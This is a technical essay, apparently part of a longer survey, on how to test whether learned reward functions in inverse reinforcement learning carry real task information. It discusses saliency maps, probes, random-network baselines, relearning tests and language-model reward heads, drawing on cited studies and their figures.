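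Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied these tools to reward networks, which they believed nobody had done before. They ran an expert policy, recorded the true reward of each transition, and trained the networks on those rewards by regression rather than IRL. They expected this to give more accurate rewards than learning from human data, which makes the flaws they found more striking.

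The first environment was an 11 × 11 grid, shown as a greyscale image, in which the goal appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent received 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward network received one image from before each move and one from after. To compute the true reward, a program has to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. But the gradients were much larger for the second image than for the first, so the network was very unlikely to be doing this.

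Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was. This works during training because the agent hides the goal when it reaches it. They tested the guess with hand-made images, known as counterfactual inputs:

- With no goal anywhere, the output was close to 1, although the true reward was 0.
- With two goals and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0, although the true reward was 1.
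- With many goals, the output was negative, although the true reward was again 1.

The gradients suggested where to look, and the counterfactual inputs then confirmed what the network computed. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) makes the same distinction for Atari agents. It argues that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, but that claims based on maps alone are often subjective and impossible to refute.

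The ratio of the average gradients for the two images could also serve as a test for training. If the initialisation scheme treats the two images alike, an untrained network is equally likely to be more sensitive to either, and the ratio should usually be near 1. A ratio far outside the range of untrained networks would show that training had changed the reward, in this case by teaching the network a shortcut.

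The other environments were two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. The networks received the last four frames, and Michaud and colleagues made the maps by blurring parts of the screen. In Breakout, the network's output depended mostly on the ball's position. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the score display, which changes in the same frame that earns the reward. Breakout updates its score one frame too late to help. When they removed the score, the Breakout network's outputs did not change, but the Seaquest network's became much noisier.

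They then trained new agents on the true and learned rewards, with and without the score on screen, and measured the true return:

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

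In Seaquest, the learned reward's relative performance rose from 41% to 58% when the feature marked as most important on the map was removed. The rise may be chance, since the table gives one figure per setting with no measure of spread, but there is no sign of the collapse that the map might suggest. In a version of the grid task with two goals, the network's output was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, instead of 1 and 0, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

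Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat every change in output as equally important. Rescaling a reward changes every output without affecting the agent's behaviour. But a change as small as swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can redirect the agent. In the grid with two goals, the learned reward was roughly a scaled-down version of the true reward, minus a constant. They suggest that measures such as EPIC could be a starting point for better methods.

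Canonicalising would remove the shift and the shaping in such cases, but it wouldn't change the Atari maps. Those networks received only the state after the move, and the EPIC formula subtracts a constant from such a reward. Canonicalising also wouldn't remove the noise in Seaquest, which was a real change in the reward even though it did little damage to the policy. The study also has no untrained networks for comparison. Blurring a bright score display might change a random network's output more than blurring dark water does, so the map alone doesn't prove that training made the display important.

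### Probes and the untrained control

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's hidden activations. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. Even if a probe on a reward network can predict whether the agent is near the goal, the network hasn't necessarily learned about the goal.

An untrained network may pass the same test. In the ten-cell example, a hyperplane could pick out cell 7 from the activities of 64 random hidden units. Adding more states doesn't help much at first. By Cover's count, a probe with 64 inputs and an offset can fit a random labelling of 100 states about 99.9% of the time, if the states' activities are in general position. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on states it was not trained on, and subtract the accuracy of the same probe on untrained networks.

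*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two kinds of false positives. The easy ones disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons. In the harder ones, a probe clearly beats chance but does not beat a randomised network. The paper's test against random networks removes some of these findings and substantially shrinks the remaining effects.

A probe can do better on a trained network than on untrained ones even if the reward doesn't depend on the property, because probes detect information in the activities whether or not later layers use it. In a reward network, this dependence is easy to check at the last hidden layer. The researcher removes the component of the activities along the probe's direction, recomputes the canonical reward, and compares the change with that from removing a random direction.

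### Hidden activities under four initialisation schemes

How much an untrained network's activations reveal depends heavily on its inputs. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) studied agents learning to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some agents received camera images. Others received short numerical codes from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) trained on 10,000 images before the agents began to learn.

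Researchers recorded each policy network's activations during three successful episodes, projected them onto three dimensions, and coloured each point by the reward the agent received at that moment. In the trained networks, points with similar rewards lay close together. A similar arrangement appeared in the untrained network that received codes, but not in the one that received images. With the codes, it appeared under all four initialisation schemes tested: He, orthogonal, a one-sided distribution with a long tail, and a U-shaped distribution.

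These networks compute policies, so the result applies to reward networks only by analogy. The evidence is also limited to plots that the reader has to judge by eye. Each episode lasted at most 40 actions, and successive frames of an episode tend to have similar codes and similar rewards. Any smooth function of the codes would place those frames close together, so colouring the points by time instead of reward might look just as orderly. A probe that predicts reward from the activities could rely on the same pattern, which is a reason to test it on whole episodes not used to train it. The plots are still a clear warning that a reward network fed with good codes may look as if it has learned the task before its first update.

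### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a network without requiring a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. It rewrites each list of hidden activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researcher then collects the inputs that activate a direction, uses a language model to describe what they have in common, and scores the description by how well it predicts the direction's activity on other inputs.

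In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether only trained networks get high automated interpretability scores. They compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with each model's own starting weights and with two randomised copies whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In many settings, the random versions scored close to the trained model, particularly for the larger models. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual input. Its scores were near chance, so the scoring does detect a complete lack of structure.

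In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random models mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth. A description such as "active on this word" is easy to write and predicts the activity of a single-word feature well, so simple features can score as highly as abstract ones. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* calls the results valid but partly attributes them to this scoring procedure.

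Heap and colleagues suggest the structure may already be in the data. If an input x is a sparse combination Dz of some underlying features z, a random weight matrix W turns it into (WD)z, which is a sparse combination of the same features in new directions. The inputs of a reward network often have this form, for example when they list the objects in a room. A feature that responds to a door therefore shows only that doors appear in the data. The problem may be less severe outside language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

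Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and instead randomised the autoencoder, fixing part of it at random values and training the rest. Its interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one, and its features did almost as well in probing (0.69 against 0.72). In one version, each direction could move as long as its cosine with its random start stayed at 0.8 or more. The versions with completely fixed parts are a more informative comparison, because a direction that moves within this limit can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a learned one, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of their main model typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

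In a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four popular designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. So neither an accurate reconstruction nor a readable list of features is evidence of learning in a reward network. A difference between the kinds of features found in trained and untrained reward networks would be better evidence, provided the researcher runs the same procedure on both with the same transitions.

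### Singular values of the weight matrices

Spectral tests examine the weights without any inputs. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the factors by which it does so. In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how these values are distributed for large random matrices. If an m × n matrix has independent entries with mean zero and variance v, nearly all its singular values lie between

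√v · |√m − √n| and √v · (√m + √n)

For a square layer, the range is 0 to 2√(nv). Under the Xavier scheme, nv is 1, so the upper edge is 2. In a layer of 64 × 64 weights, the largest singular value is typically about 1.94, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between draws. A layer with a singular value of 3 would clearly not be a random draw.

Training tends to produce such outliers because each update adds weight along a few directions. Suppose the updates add up to a single direction with strength θ, unrelated to the initial weights. A result that Florent Benaych-Georges and Raj Rao Nadakuditi published in 2012 implies that a large square matrix then has an outlier at θ + nv/θ, but only if θ exceeds √(nv). Below that threshold the random weights hide the change completely. A change of strength 1.2 would give:

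| Scheme | Upper edge of random values | Threshold for θ | Outlier for θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 2.83 | 1.41 | None |
| Xavier | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| PyTorch default | 1.15 | 0.58 | 1.48 |

The same learning is therefore obvious when training starts from PyTorch's default weights, barely detectable with Xavier initialization and invisible with He initialization. A missing outlier doesn't show that a reward is untrained. In the lazy regime, the change in a hidden layer also gets weaker as the layer gets wider, so a wide network can fit its demonstrations without producing an outlier.

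The Marchenko–Pastur range is the wrong null for orthogonal initialisation, which makes all the singular values of a square layer equal. An untrained orthogonal layer would therefore fail a test for independent random weights. Simulating the layer's actual initialisation scheme is safer. A researcher who has saved the initial weights can also subtract them and examine the change, which avoids the need for a threshold.

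The direction of an outlier is more informative than its size. In the ten-cell example, training raises the first layer's contribution to the reward for cell 7 and lowers it for the other cells. If the cells' descriptions are perpendicular, the strongest input direction of the change to the first layer should therefore point mainly towards the description of cell 7.

### Training on shuffled demonstrations

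Training on aimless demonstrations also changes the weights, so a change in them is little evidence of what they encode. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues ran into this problem when looking for a reward inside a small language model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They picked the five layers whose weights had changed most and had GPT-4 describe 50 features from them. The descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 of these features, compared with 13 of 50 in the original model. If the descriptions were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. They conclude that the features can't show that the model had internalised the reward, and suspect that the film reviews they used as inputs influenced the descriptions.

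Adebayo and colleagues used a stronger control for saliency maps. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network was fully trained but could only guess on new images. Plain gradients differed substantially between the two networks. For the second network, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an image, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

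In IRL, the equivalent is to train a reward network on demonstrations with the goal removed. It is better to generate these control demonstrations by choosing each action at random and running that policy in the environment than by shuffling the recorded actions among the recorded states. Shuffling can leave the goal in place. In the ten-cell example, every action is "enter cell 7", so shuffling changes nothing. On a grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, a shuffled demonstrator would still move mostly right and down. Running the random policy in the environment also ensures that the demonstrations contain only possible transitions. Otherwise, an adversarial method such as AIRL could learn to recognise the impossible ones.

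Random demonstrations have a different weakness. They give the network less to learn. Over 100 random moves, the demonstrator enters each of the ten cells about 10 times, with a standard deviation of 3. A maximum-entropy reward fitted to these counts varies between cells with a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with 1.35 for the demonstrator who enters cell 7 91% of the time. The real demonstrations would therefore change the weights more, and a spectral test could distinguish the two networks by the size of the change alone.

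This difference disappears when the control network is trained on demonstrations of another goal. A network trained on a demonstrator who prefers cell 2 should have weight changes about as large as the original's, equally strong outliers and equally accurate probes. The original network can still be distinguished because the strongest direction of its weight change points towards cell 7, and removing that direction lowers the reward of cell 7 relative to the other cells. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 such control networks.

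## Can a new agent learn the task from the reward alone?

Relearning directly tests whether an agent can learn the task from the learned reward. The researcher freezes the reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch, and checks whether that agent performs the demonstrator's task. Changes inside the reward network show that training affected it, but not whether an agent could learn anything from it.

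### How the test works

1. Freeze the learned reward and train several agents on it, each with fresh random weights and no access to the demonstrations.
2. Measure the return that each agent earns under the true reward, and average over the agents.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with N untrained reward networks, with a positive and a negative constant, and with the true reward. Use the same reinforcement learning algorithm, settings and number of training steps throughout.
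4. Rank the learned reward's average return among those of the untrained networks to obtain a p-value.

If nobody knows the true reward, as with human demonstrations, the researcher can count how often the agents complete the task instead.

The true reward shows how well the algorithm can do in the time available, which gives a natural scale:

relative score = (J_learned − J_random) / (J_true − J_random)

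Each J is the average true return of agents trained on that kind of reward. A learned reward scores 0 if it trains agents no better than a typical untrained network does, and 1 if it trains them as well as the true reward does.

The test takes a lot of computation. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 untrained networks, and training five agents on each takes 95 runs. Extra agents make each network's average more precise, but they can't replace extra networks, because the flaws in a reward affect every agent trained on it.

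In the ten-cell example, the p-value can't fall much below 0.10, because one in ten independent random rewards ranks cell 7 first and trains an agent as well as a perfect reward would. In larger environments, agents trained on random rewards usually perform the task by accident less often, so the test is more sensitive.

### The agent trained alongside the reward

Many studies of reward learning report only the performance of the agent trained alongside the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call this agent the sampler and call a new agent trained only on the learned reward the relearner. They argue that if a reward can't train a relearner, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward.

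Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* how IRL can produce a policy that performs the task but a reward that fails to train a new agent to do it. Many early IRL algorithms trained a policy to convergence after every change to the reward, so the final policy showed what an agent could learn from the final reward. Methods such as AIRL alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, so the policy is trained on a sequence of rewards, each of which corrected the mistakes the policy was making at the time.

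Suppose the sampler in the ten-cell example starts out mostly in cell 2. The algorithm lowers the reward of cell 2, the sampler moves to cell 5, the algorithm lowers that cell's reward, and so on until the sampler settles in cell 7. Later updates use data only from cells that the sampler or the demonstrator still enters. Because the rewards of all the cells depend on the same network weights, those updates can push the reward of cell 2 back above that of cell 7. The sampler's behaviour doesn't change because it no longer tries cell 2, but a new agent trained on this reward will try cell 2 and stay there.

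### Better samplers, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues tested relearning in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forwards and loses some for effort. They learned the rewards from preferences, not demonstrations. In each run, a simulated judge compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips and was more likely to prefer the clip with the higher true return. They varied the sampler's total training between one and eight million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

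Samplers with more training earned higher true returns, but relearners trained on their rewards earned lower ones, so judging the rewards by the samplers' returns would have ranked them in the wrong order. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips are responsible. A sampler trained for eight million steps produced mostly good clips, while one trained for a million steps produced clips of every quality. A relearner starts out running badly, and the eight-million-step sampler's clips contain the least information about that stage.

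Their second environment was a 20 × 20 grid in which a wall with a two-cell gap separates an inside half from an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Here they computed the relearner's policy exactly, so any failure had to come from the reward. When the reward was a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The samplers had rarely gone outside, so the data hardly constrained the rewards there, and some outside cells had very high values by chance. When they averaged five networks, which tends to cancel such errors, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' own performance barely changed.

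Longer sampler training does not always harm the reward. On a 10 × 10 grid with a reward for reaching one corner, relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and extra sampler training did not make the relearners noticeably worse, even though the EPIC distance to the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps. None of these experiments included untrained reward networks, so they don't show whether the worst rewards were better than random ones.

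### Adversarial IRL on a robot arm

Glazer and colleagues found a similar failure in rewards learned from demonstrations. They worked with Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and split the reward into two parts. The agent always received a known reward for the task, such as reaching a target. They used a version of AIRL to learn the other part from demonstrations. This part was a preference for moving the gripper at a certain speed in one experiment, and for actions of a certain total size in another.

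With 60,000 demonstrations of a single task, the agent trained alongside the reward learned the right speed, but a new agent trained on the final reward for the same task and target did not. Two other tasks gave similar results. The correlation between the learned and true speed rewards was only 0.18. Shaping can lower a correlation without changing the best policy, so the low correlation alone would be weak evidence against the reward. But the new agent's failure shows a problem beyond shaping, either in the reward or in the new agent's training.

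More varied demonstrations helped. When the demonstrations covered five targets of one task, new agents reached 82–93% of the desired speed on new targets of that task, but only 20–50% on other tasks. When the demonstrations covered six tasks with five targets each, the reward also worked on a task that the demonstrations had not included:

| Reward for the new agent | Speed (target 0.8) | Action size (target 3) |
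|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true preference | 0.81 | 2.95 |
| Task reward and learned preference | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |

The last row is a constant-reward baseline, because those agents received no reward for speed or action size. Agents trained on the learned reward closed about 76% of the gap from that baseline in speed and 86% in action size.

The baseline agent, which had only the task reward, already moved at 40% of the desired speed, so the 20–50% in Glazer and colleagues' single-task results may reflect no transfer at all. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tasks. Glazer and colleagues also did not test untrained networks.

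### Rewards that are high only near the demonstrations

Szot and colleagues traced poor relearning to the shape of the reward. In their simplest task, a point has five steps to reach a goal in the centre of a plane. Four demonstrations approach the goal from different sides, forming an X. The AIRL reward formed an X too, with high values along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low values elsewhere, so an agent that starts between the arms gets almost no indication of which way to go.

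Their own method, BC-IRL, updates the policy on the current reward, measures how much the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's, and then adjusts the reward so that the policy update would have reduced this difference. The policy explores many states during training, so the reward also has to guide it in states outside the demonstrations. In the point task, the resulting reward rose smoothly towards the goal from every side.

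The table shows the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, over three seeds. Guided cost learning and f-IRL are two other maximum-entropy methods.

| Method | Agent trained alongside the reward | New agent, same starts | New agent, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

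Guided cost learning had the best result in the first column and the worst in the other two. AIRL's result on new starts is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.78.

Szot and colleagues then used a simulated robot arm that had to move its tip to within 10 cm of a goal. During reward learning, the goals came from a cube with 20 cm sides. The researchers then trained new agents in larger regions that excluded the starting states and goals used for reward learning:

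| Side of the larger region | BC-IRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 98% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 88% |
| 55 cm | 78% | 34% |

In the largest region, copying AIRL's original policy without further training gave a 42% success rate, so training a new agent on the AIRL reward was no improvement. For BC-IRL, the copied policy reached 49% and the new agents 78%.

### Why a constant reward can succeed

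Agents trained on an uninformative constant reward can still do well if episodes can end early. The agent receives nothing after an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of zero forever, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one short episodes. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Episode ends after | Reward +1 per step | Reward −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 2.71 | −2.71 |
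| 10 steps | 6.51 | −6.51 |
| Never | 10 | −10 |

If episodes end when a robot falls over, a reward of +1 per step trains it to stay upright. If they end when the robot reaches its goal, a reward of −1 per step trains it to get there fast. With the signs swapped, the robot would learn to fall at once in the first case and to avoid the goal in the second.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They fixed the output of GAIL's discriminator at 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward −log(1 − D) was always 0.69. Agents trained on this constant reward scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. Without using any demonstrations, they did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions directly.

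The same bias can ruin a reward that contains information. In another example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator assigns a probability of 1/2 that the move from 1 to 2 came from the demonstrator, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the backward move. The rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the demonstrator's route has a return of 1.78, and the route with one detour has 2.44. If we freeze this reward, a new agent can get a return of 34.8 by moving back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever.

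AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it doesn't avoid the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's transitions, which makes most of the policy's rewards negative, so the agent may learn to end episodes early. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends. If that reward is c, ending an episode adds γc/(1 − γ) to the final step's return, or 9c with γ = 0.9. On a simulated arm that had to reach a block quickly, GAIL with the positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, whereas their method learned the task. A new agent trained on the learned reward also needs this end reward, or the bias returns. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions (2020)* adds that the solution can hinder learning when episodes can end in either success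 or failure.

Untrained reward networks can benefit from the same effect. If the descriptions of all states are very similar, as with the similarity of 0.99 in the earlier calculation, an untrained network's reward is almost constant. In a network without biases, that constant is positive for half of all random draws of the weights. About half of such untrained networks would then reward survival in a task like Hopper, and a learned reward that only rewarded survival would not stand out from them.

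The simplest way to keep a constant reward from favouring longer or shorter episodes is to give every episode the same length. If that isn't possible, the researcher should not shift the rewards before training the new agent. Subtracting the mean, a common step in normalisation, could turn a reward for survival into a penalty.

### Recent experiments and their baselines

Recent IRL papers train new agents from scratch, but random rewards appear to be missing from their baselines. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers a reward without alternating between reward and policy updates, so its method has no sampler to report. For a maze and a simulated kitchen, the paper evaluates the reward by training a new agent on it and comparing the results with those of eight other methods. This ranks the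 methods, but it doesn't show how well an agent would do if it were trained on the reward from an untrained network.

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, used records of 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, learned rewards with several methods, and trained new agents to sail from a starting cell to a goal within 512 steps. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agents arrived, averaged over three seeds:

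| Reward for the new agent | Goal reached |
|---|---|
| AIRL with a state-only reward | 80.9% |
| GAIL's discriminator | 61.7% |
| PEMIRL, which infers a separate reward for each ship | 59.2% |
| AIRL without the shaping term | 59.1% |
| Weighted sum of features | 17.5% |
| None (random moves) | 8.9% |

The agent trained alongside the PEMIRL reward reached the goal in only 4.2% of episodes. The performance of an agent trained alongside a reward therefore doesn't prove whether the reward is good.

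An agent that moves at random is a much weaker baseline than one trained on random rewards. Episodes end at the goal, so a constant reward of −1 would encourage the agent to arrive quickly. Even random moves reach the goal in about one episode in eleven, so the agent would have successes to learn from, and its inputs include the goal's distance and direction. An agent trained on this constant might do very well. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 80.9% came from the voyages and how much from rewards that happened to be negative along the way.

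The weighted sum of features shows the opposite bias. Its agents reached the goal in up to 38.5% of episodes, but the rate fell to 17.5% as they learned that staying in high-reward cells earned more reward than reaching the goal. GAIL's reward can't be negative either, yet its agents reached the goal fairly often, so a positive reward does not always lead to loitering. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained each agent for 200 rounds, and longer training might have changed the result.

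### When a good reward fails the test

A new agent can also fail because it doesn't find the behaviour the reward favours. Szot and colleagues gave their new agents five million training steps in the point task. When they trained agents on the AIRL reward for 15 million steps instead, the average squared distance from the goal fell to 0.08 from new starting positions. The X-shaped reward peaked near the goal, but agents that started away from the demonstrated paths needed longer to find the peak.

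Some correct rewards are almost impossible to learn from. If a task needs 20 particular moves in a row, with four options each time, and the only reward comes at the end, random exploration succeeds about once in 10¹² attempts. If the true reward is just as sparse, agents trained on it will fail too, which reveals the problem. But if the true reward also rewards progress along the way, agents trained on it will succeed while agents trained on the sparse learned reward fail, even when both rewards have the same optimal policy.

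Shaping can affect the outcome for the same reason. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also ran the original PEMIRL code. New agents trained on its reward reached the goal in 35% of episodes, and in 43% when the reward included a shaping term from the same network. The standard deviation between seeds was more than 20 percentage points in both cases, so the difference may be due to chance.

To find the cause of a failure, a researcher can compare the relearner with the demonstrator under the learned reward. If the relearner earns less than the demonstrator, it has failed to find behaviour that earns more reward, and the researcher should try longer training, another algorithm, or exact planning if the environment is small enough. Starting some episodes partway through a demonstration can also help, as long as the agents with random rewards get the same help. If the relearner earns at least as much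 learned reward as the demonstrator but performs the task badly, the reward is wrong.

In the ten-cell example, suppose the relearner settles in cell 2. If the learned reward is 1.2 for cell 2 and 1 for cell 7, the relearner earns 12 and the demonstrator 10, so the reward is at fault. If the reward for cell 2 is instead 0.99, then strictly speaking the optimisation failed. But ordinary algorithms can't reliably resolve such a near-tie, which still counts against using the reward to train an agent.

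## Do the tests carry over to language models?

When researchers infer a reward from a language model's behaviour, the reward network and any agent trained with that reward usually start from a model pretrained on huge amounts of text. A random reward may therefore contain useful features, and an agent may improve even if its reward carries no information about the task.

### The language model as demonstrator

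For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The demonstrator is usually a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the responses. IRL tries to infer that reward from the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

RLHF usually also penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point, the reference model. If training reaches the optimum, the probability of response y to prompt x is

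π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If the RLHF run came close to its optimum, someone with access to both models can therefore calculate the reward without training anything, much as Cao and colleagues' formula gives the rewards that fit a known policy. Someone who has only the model's text has to train a reward network.

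### Inferring a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to make two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. They used a toxicity classifier as the true reward, then tried to recover that reward by IRL.

Their reward network is a linear output layer, or head, on a frozen language model. It computes R(o) = w · h(o) + b, where h(o) is the model's hidden representation of the text o. Each training pair consists of a non-toxic text o⁺ and a toxic text o⁻, with margin x = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻). Training minimises a loss of −x if x is positive and −2x if x is negative, so the margin counts double when the toxic text gets the higher reward. The main experiments used larger penalties. This is a form of max-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the demonstrator's behaviour as far above the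 alternatives as possible.

The offset b cancels out of x, so this loss does not determine which texts get a reward above zero. The loss also has no minimum if some w ranks all the pairs correctly, because doubling w doubles every margin and so lowers the loss. Tests on these rewards should therefore ignore scale and offset.

In a first demonstration, the 70M model completed sentences such as "The [entity] is [adjective]". On 500 sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred reward identified non-toxic sentences with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.92, which corresponds to an accuracy of 79%. Its rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.40.

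The main experiment used 2,000 online comments, 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. The training pairs were comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, which stood in for a perfect demonstrator, so the method was close to ordinary supervised classification.

| | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 84.15% | 88.52% |
| Reported F1 score | 82.36% | 86.19% |
| Toxic test comments recognised | 50.0% | 95.2% |
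| Non-toxic test comments recognised | 99.2% | 74.0% |
| Average reward, non-toxic comments | 11.06 | 7.10 |
| Average reward, toxic comments | 1.07 | −18.63 |

The recognition rates imply accuracies of 74.6% and 84.6%, well below the reported figures. The arbitrary offset may explain some of this shortfall. The 70M model's reward averages above zero on toxic comments, so a threshold at zero misses half of them, even though the two groups' averages are about 1.9 standard deviations apart. The 410M model separates the groups better, with a gap of 2.7 standard deviations.

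High accuracy on human labels doesn't show that IRL recovered the demonstrator's reward. The inferred 410M reward agreed with the true reward on 72.0% of the test comments and was right on another 14.6% that the true reward got wrong. The true reward's accuracy, calculated from these figures, was about 83%. Two classifiers that are 83% and 85% accurate and make unrelated errors would agree on about 73% of comments, close to the observed 72.0%. A copy of the true reward would have shared its mistakes, so the inferred reward appears to be a separate toxicity classifier.

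Joselowitz and colleagues did not report results for an untrained head. Their closest control is a set of rewards inferred from models whose RLHF had failed. With a threshold at zero, the reward inferred from the 70M model labelled every test comment non-toxic and was 50% accurate, while the one from the 410M model was 58% accurate. But the 70M model's inferred reward averaged 406.15 for one group of comments and 407.34 for the other, with standard deviations of about 1. Subtracting the offset leaves a gap of 1.2 standard deviations between the groups, though the toxic comments may have the higher average.

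The researchers also tested whether the rewards were robust to Gaussian noise. The 70M reward kept its accuracy up to a noise level of 0.005 and then got worse, while the 410M reward stayed stable under much stronger noise. But the rewards from the failed demonstrators were stable too, because their outputs were so large that the noise hardly mattered. Multiplying a random head's weights by 1,000 would have the same effect, so this test can't distinguish learned rewards from random ones.

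Finally, they used the inferred rewards for a new round of RLHF. The table shows the probability of a toxic response on a standard set of prompts:

| Reward used for training | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| True reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Inferred from good demonstrations | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| Inferred after failed RLHF | 16.51% | 23.60% |

For the 70M model, the good inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as the true one, while the bad one increased it. This suggests that training on an arbitrary reward would not have been enough to reduce toxicity. The 410M results are less informative, because even the true reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

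### Random heads on a pretrained model

When the learned reward is a trained head on a frozen language model, the matching random reward is a randomly initialized head on the same model. A fully random network would be too easy to beat, because it also lacks what the language model learned in pretraining. The matching random reward is the same if developers fine-tune the whole model, because training still starts from the pretrained model with a random head.

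Random, untrained reward heads average 50% accuracy at picking the better of two responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, with ties counting as half. A random head is as likely to compute a given reward function as its negative, so for every head that scores 70%, there is an equally likely one that scores 30%.

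A single random head can still score well above 50%, because it ranks every pair with the same weights, so its errors are not independent. Suppose the best possible head scores 90%, and the differences between preferred and rejected responses follow a normal distribution with equal spread in k directions. A head at angle θ to the best one then has accuracy Φ(1.28 cos θ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = 500, random heads are nearly perpendicular to the best one, and only about one in six scores above 52%. With k = 10, one in six scores above 66%, and the best of 60 random heads typically scores about 80%. A researcher who picks the best of several learned heads by test accuracy should therefore pick the best of several random heads the same way.

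This null distribution is cheap to compute. The language model has to process each response only once, and a researcher can then score the stored representations with 999 random heads in little time. Two further controls require training:

| Baseline | What a higher score for the learned reward would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random head, pretrained model | Training the head helped |
| Trained head, wholly random model | Pretraining helped |
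| Head trained on responses from a model without the goal | The demonstrator's goal mattered |

A wholly random model may be a surprisingly strong baseline, especially for toxicity. Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found features for individual words even in random transformers, and a trained head could use such features to detect swear words. Xu and Rivera's Llama-2 test can't replace any of these comparisons because it classified activations rather than rewards.

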